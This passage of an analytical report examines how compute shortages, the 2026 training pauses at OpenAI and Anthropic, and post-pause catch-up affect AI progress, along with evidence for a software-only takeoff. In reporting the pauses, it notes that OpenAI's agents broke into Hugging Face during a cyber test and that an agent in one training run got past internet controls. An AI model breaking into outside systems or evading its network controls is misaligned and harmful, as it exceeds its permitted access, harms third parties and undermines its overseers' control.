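How much the compute shortage would matter then depends on software. In April the AI Futures Project estimated that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. Suppose they double every four months, the largest run grows 4× a year, and software accounts for 46% of the growth in horizons, as Tadepalli estimated. If the run's growth then falls to 1.3× a year, horizons double about every seven months. If software also improves 2.8 times as fast, as in the calculation for Anthropic, they double about every three months despite the shortage. This assumes that software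 progress doesn't depend on compute. Horizons would grow much more slowly if research needs more and more chips for experiments.

### The training runs that stopped

On 11–13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped several kinds of work.

| Company | What stopped | When | What followed |
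|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Astra's release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August | The run restarted |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Two unreleased models finished training between August and October |
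| OpenAI | A training run in which an agent got past internet controls, then much other work with its most capable models | From 20 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The dates for August come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models in September, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI released safety documentation for a newer model, Astra 6.2, on 17 November. This suggests OpenAI resumed at least some of the paused work within eight weeks, unless it had largely finished training Astra 6.2 before the pause.

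The pauses probably left few chips idle. In August OpenAI stopped only particular kinds of reinforcement learning, so it could still use the chips for pretraining, experiments or paying users. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic includes models that finished training during or soon after the company's pause. A restriction on some training tasks evidently didn't prevent rapid progress, though Anthropic might have gone faster without it.

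The September pause also covered agents that use tools, which OpenAI's researchers rely on to write code and run experiments, so OpenAI may have lost AI labour as well as training time. Comparing OpenAI's research before, during and after the pause would help show how much AI contributes and how quickly a developer can recover lost progress.

### Catch-up growth after a pause

If chips arrive during a pause, a developer can start its next run on more hardware than it had when it stopped. The table shows how much its compute would grow during the pause at three rates: a recent pace for leading developers, the recent pace of additions to the world's stock, and the 2028 growth rate if factories stopped raising production.

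| Length of pause | Compute grows 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05× | 1.04× | 1.01× |
| Two months | 1.26× | 1.16× | 1.04× |
| Six months | 2× | 1.6× | 1.1× |
| One year | 4× | 2.5× | 1.3× |

The two-week pause could have added only about 5% to OpenAI's compute, too little for a visible jump. A long pause would matter more, but the extra compute available afterward would depend on how fast factories were adding chips. After a five-year pause, the next run could be almost 100 times larger if compute grew 2.5× a year, but less than four times larger if it grew 1.3× a year. Slow chip production makes a pause safer in this respect, but researchers could still find better algorithms in the meantime. If those tripled efficiency every year, a one-year pause would leave room for a jump of almost 4× in effective compute, even with chip growth of 1.3× a year.

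Whether developers would use that slack quickly is disputed. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for rapid catch-up after a pause in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and large gains came only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Progress was then very fast for two years, but the record did not quite return to its old trend before progress paused again.

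Other cases are weaker comparisons. Optical cable capacity stalled and then caught up with its trend, but it stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, which is more like the missing idea that worried Sandberg than like a ban. AI Impacts concluded that AI progress after a temporary ban would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to catch up.

It gave several reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors lose interest and skilled people move to other fields. A paused industry also buys less of its main input, which slows progress on that input. The land speed record hardly mattered to makers of jet engines, but AI is now one of the largest markets for advanced chips and memory.

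One reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, while AI may be held back by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Another suggested American warship building, which expanded enormously after the interwar naval treaties lapsed. But the United States was then at war and would have built many ships anyway, and the available naval tonnage figures proved unreliable.

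We can learn little from the history about the pauses of 2026. Companies chose to stop for only weeks, while rivals kept working, investors kept paying and suppliers kept delivering. None of the reasons AI Impacts gave for slow recovery applies to such a short stop, so OpenAI could probably have caught up quickly. A worldwide ban lasting years would build up more slack, but it would also reduce chip orders, and some planned factories would never open. The reader's objection is strongest for a pause of perhaps a year or two, long enough for chips already on order to arrive but too short for manufacturers to cut back much.

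### Signs of a software-only takeoff

A forum post from January 2026, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, lists observations that would make it more likely that AI could keep accelerating through software alone, and grades them by how much they should change people's minds. The table shows the main ones alongside evidence already available.

| Observation | Weight | Evidence so far |
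|---|---|---|
| AI progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limits | Strong | Anthropic's progress accelerated, but its compute was still growing fast |
| A randomised trial or similar study shows that gains from research labour compound | Strong | METR's trials measured how fast individuals worked, which leaves compounding untested |
| Groups with little compute keep making large contributions to algorithms | Strong | DeepSeek did so in 2025, partly by following OpenAI |
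| Methods found in small experiments work in large runs | Strong | Half of the innovations Barnett studied needed little compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grew with scale |
| A developer makes up for less compute with talent | Medium | Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 and was competing with it at the frontier |
| Companies report large gains from AI that writes code | Weak | Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code |

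The post gives little weight to coding gains because it expects that once AI researchers can do all the coding, they will be limited by research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. That is a reason for caution about most of the 2026 figures. The most informative evidence about chip limits would come from developers whose compute can no longer grow faster than supply. On present trends, that evidence won't be available until about 2028, unless a shortage of money or electricity slows a leading developer earlier.

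A commenter doubted that such evidence would help much. A software explosion might depend on some mental ability that AI can increase but people can't, such as learning far more from each experiment or inventing theory faster than any human institution could. Studies of human researchers would then be no guide to whether an explosion will happen, and the absence of one at a given level of AI ability would show only that this level wasn't enough. The post's author replied that AI would probably work much like a large human workforce early in a takeoff, so weak returns at that stage would make an explosion less likely. The commenter's view is hard to test in advance, but if the explosion hasn't come by the time AI companies' revenues have paid for perhaps 100 times more compute, it can no longer be driven by software alone.
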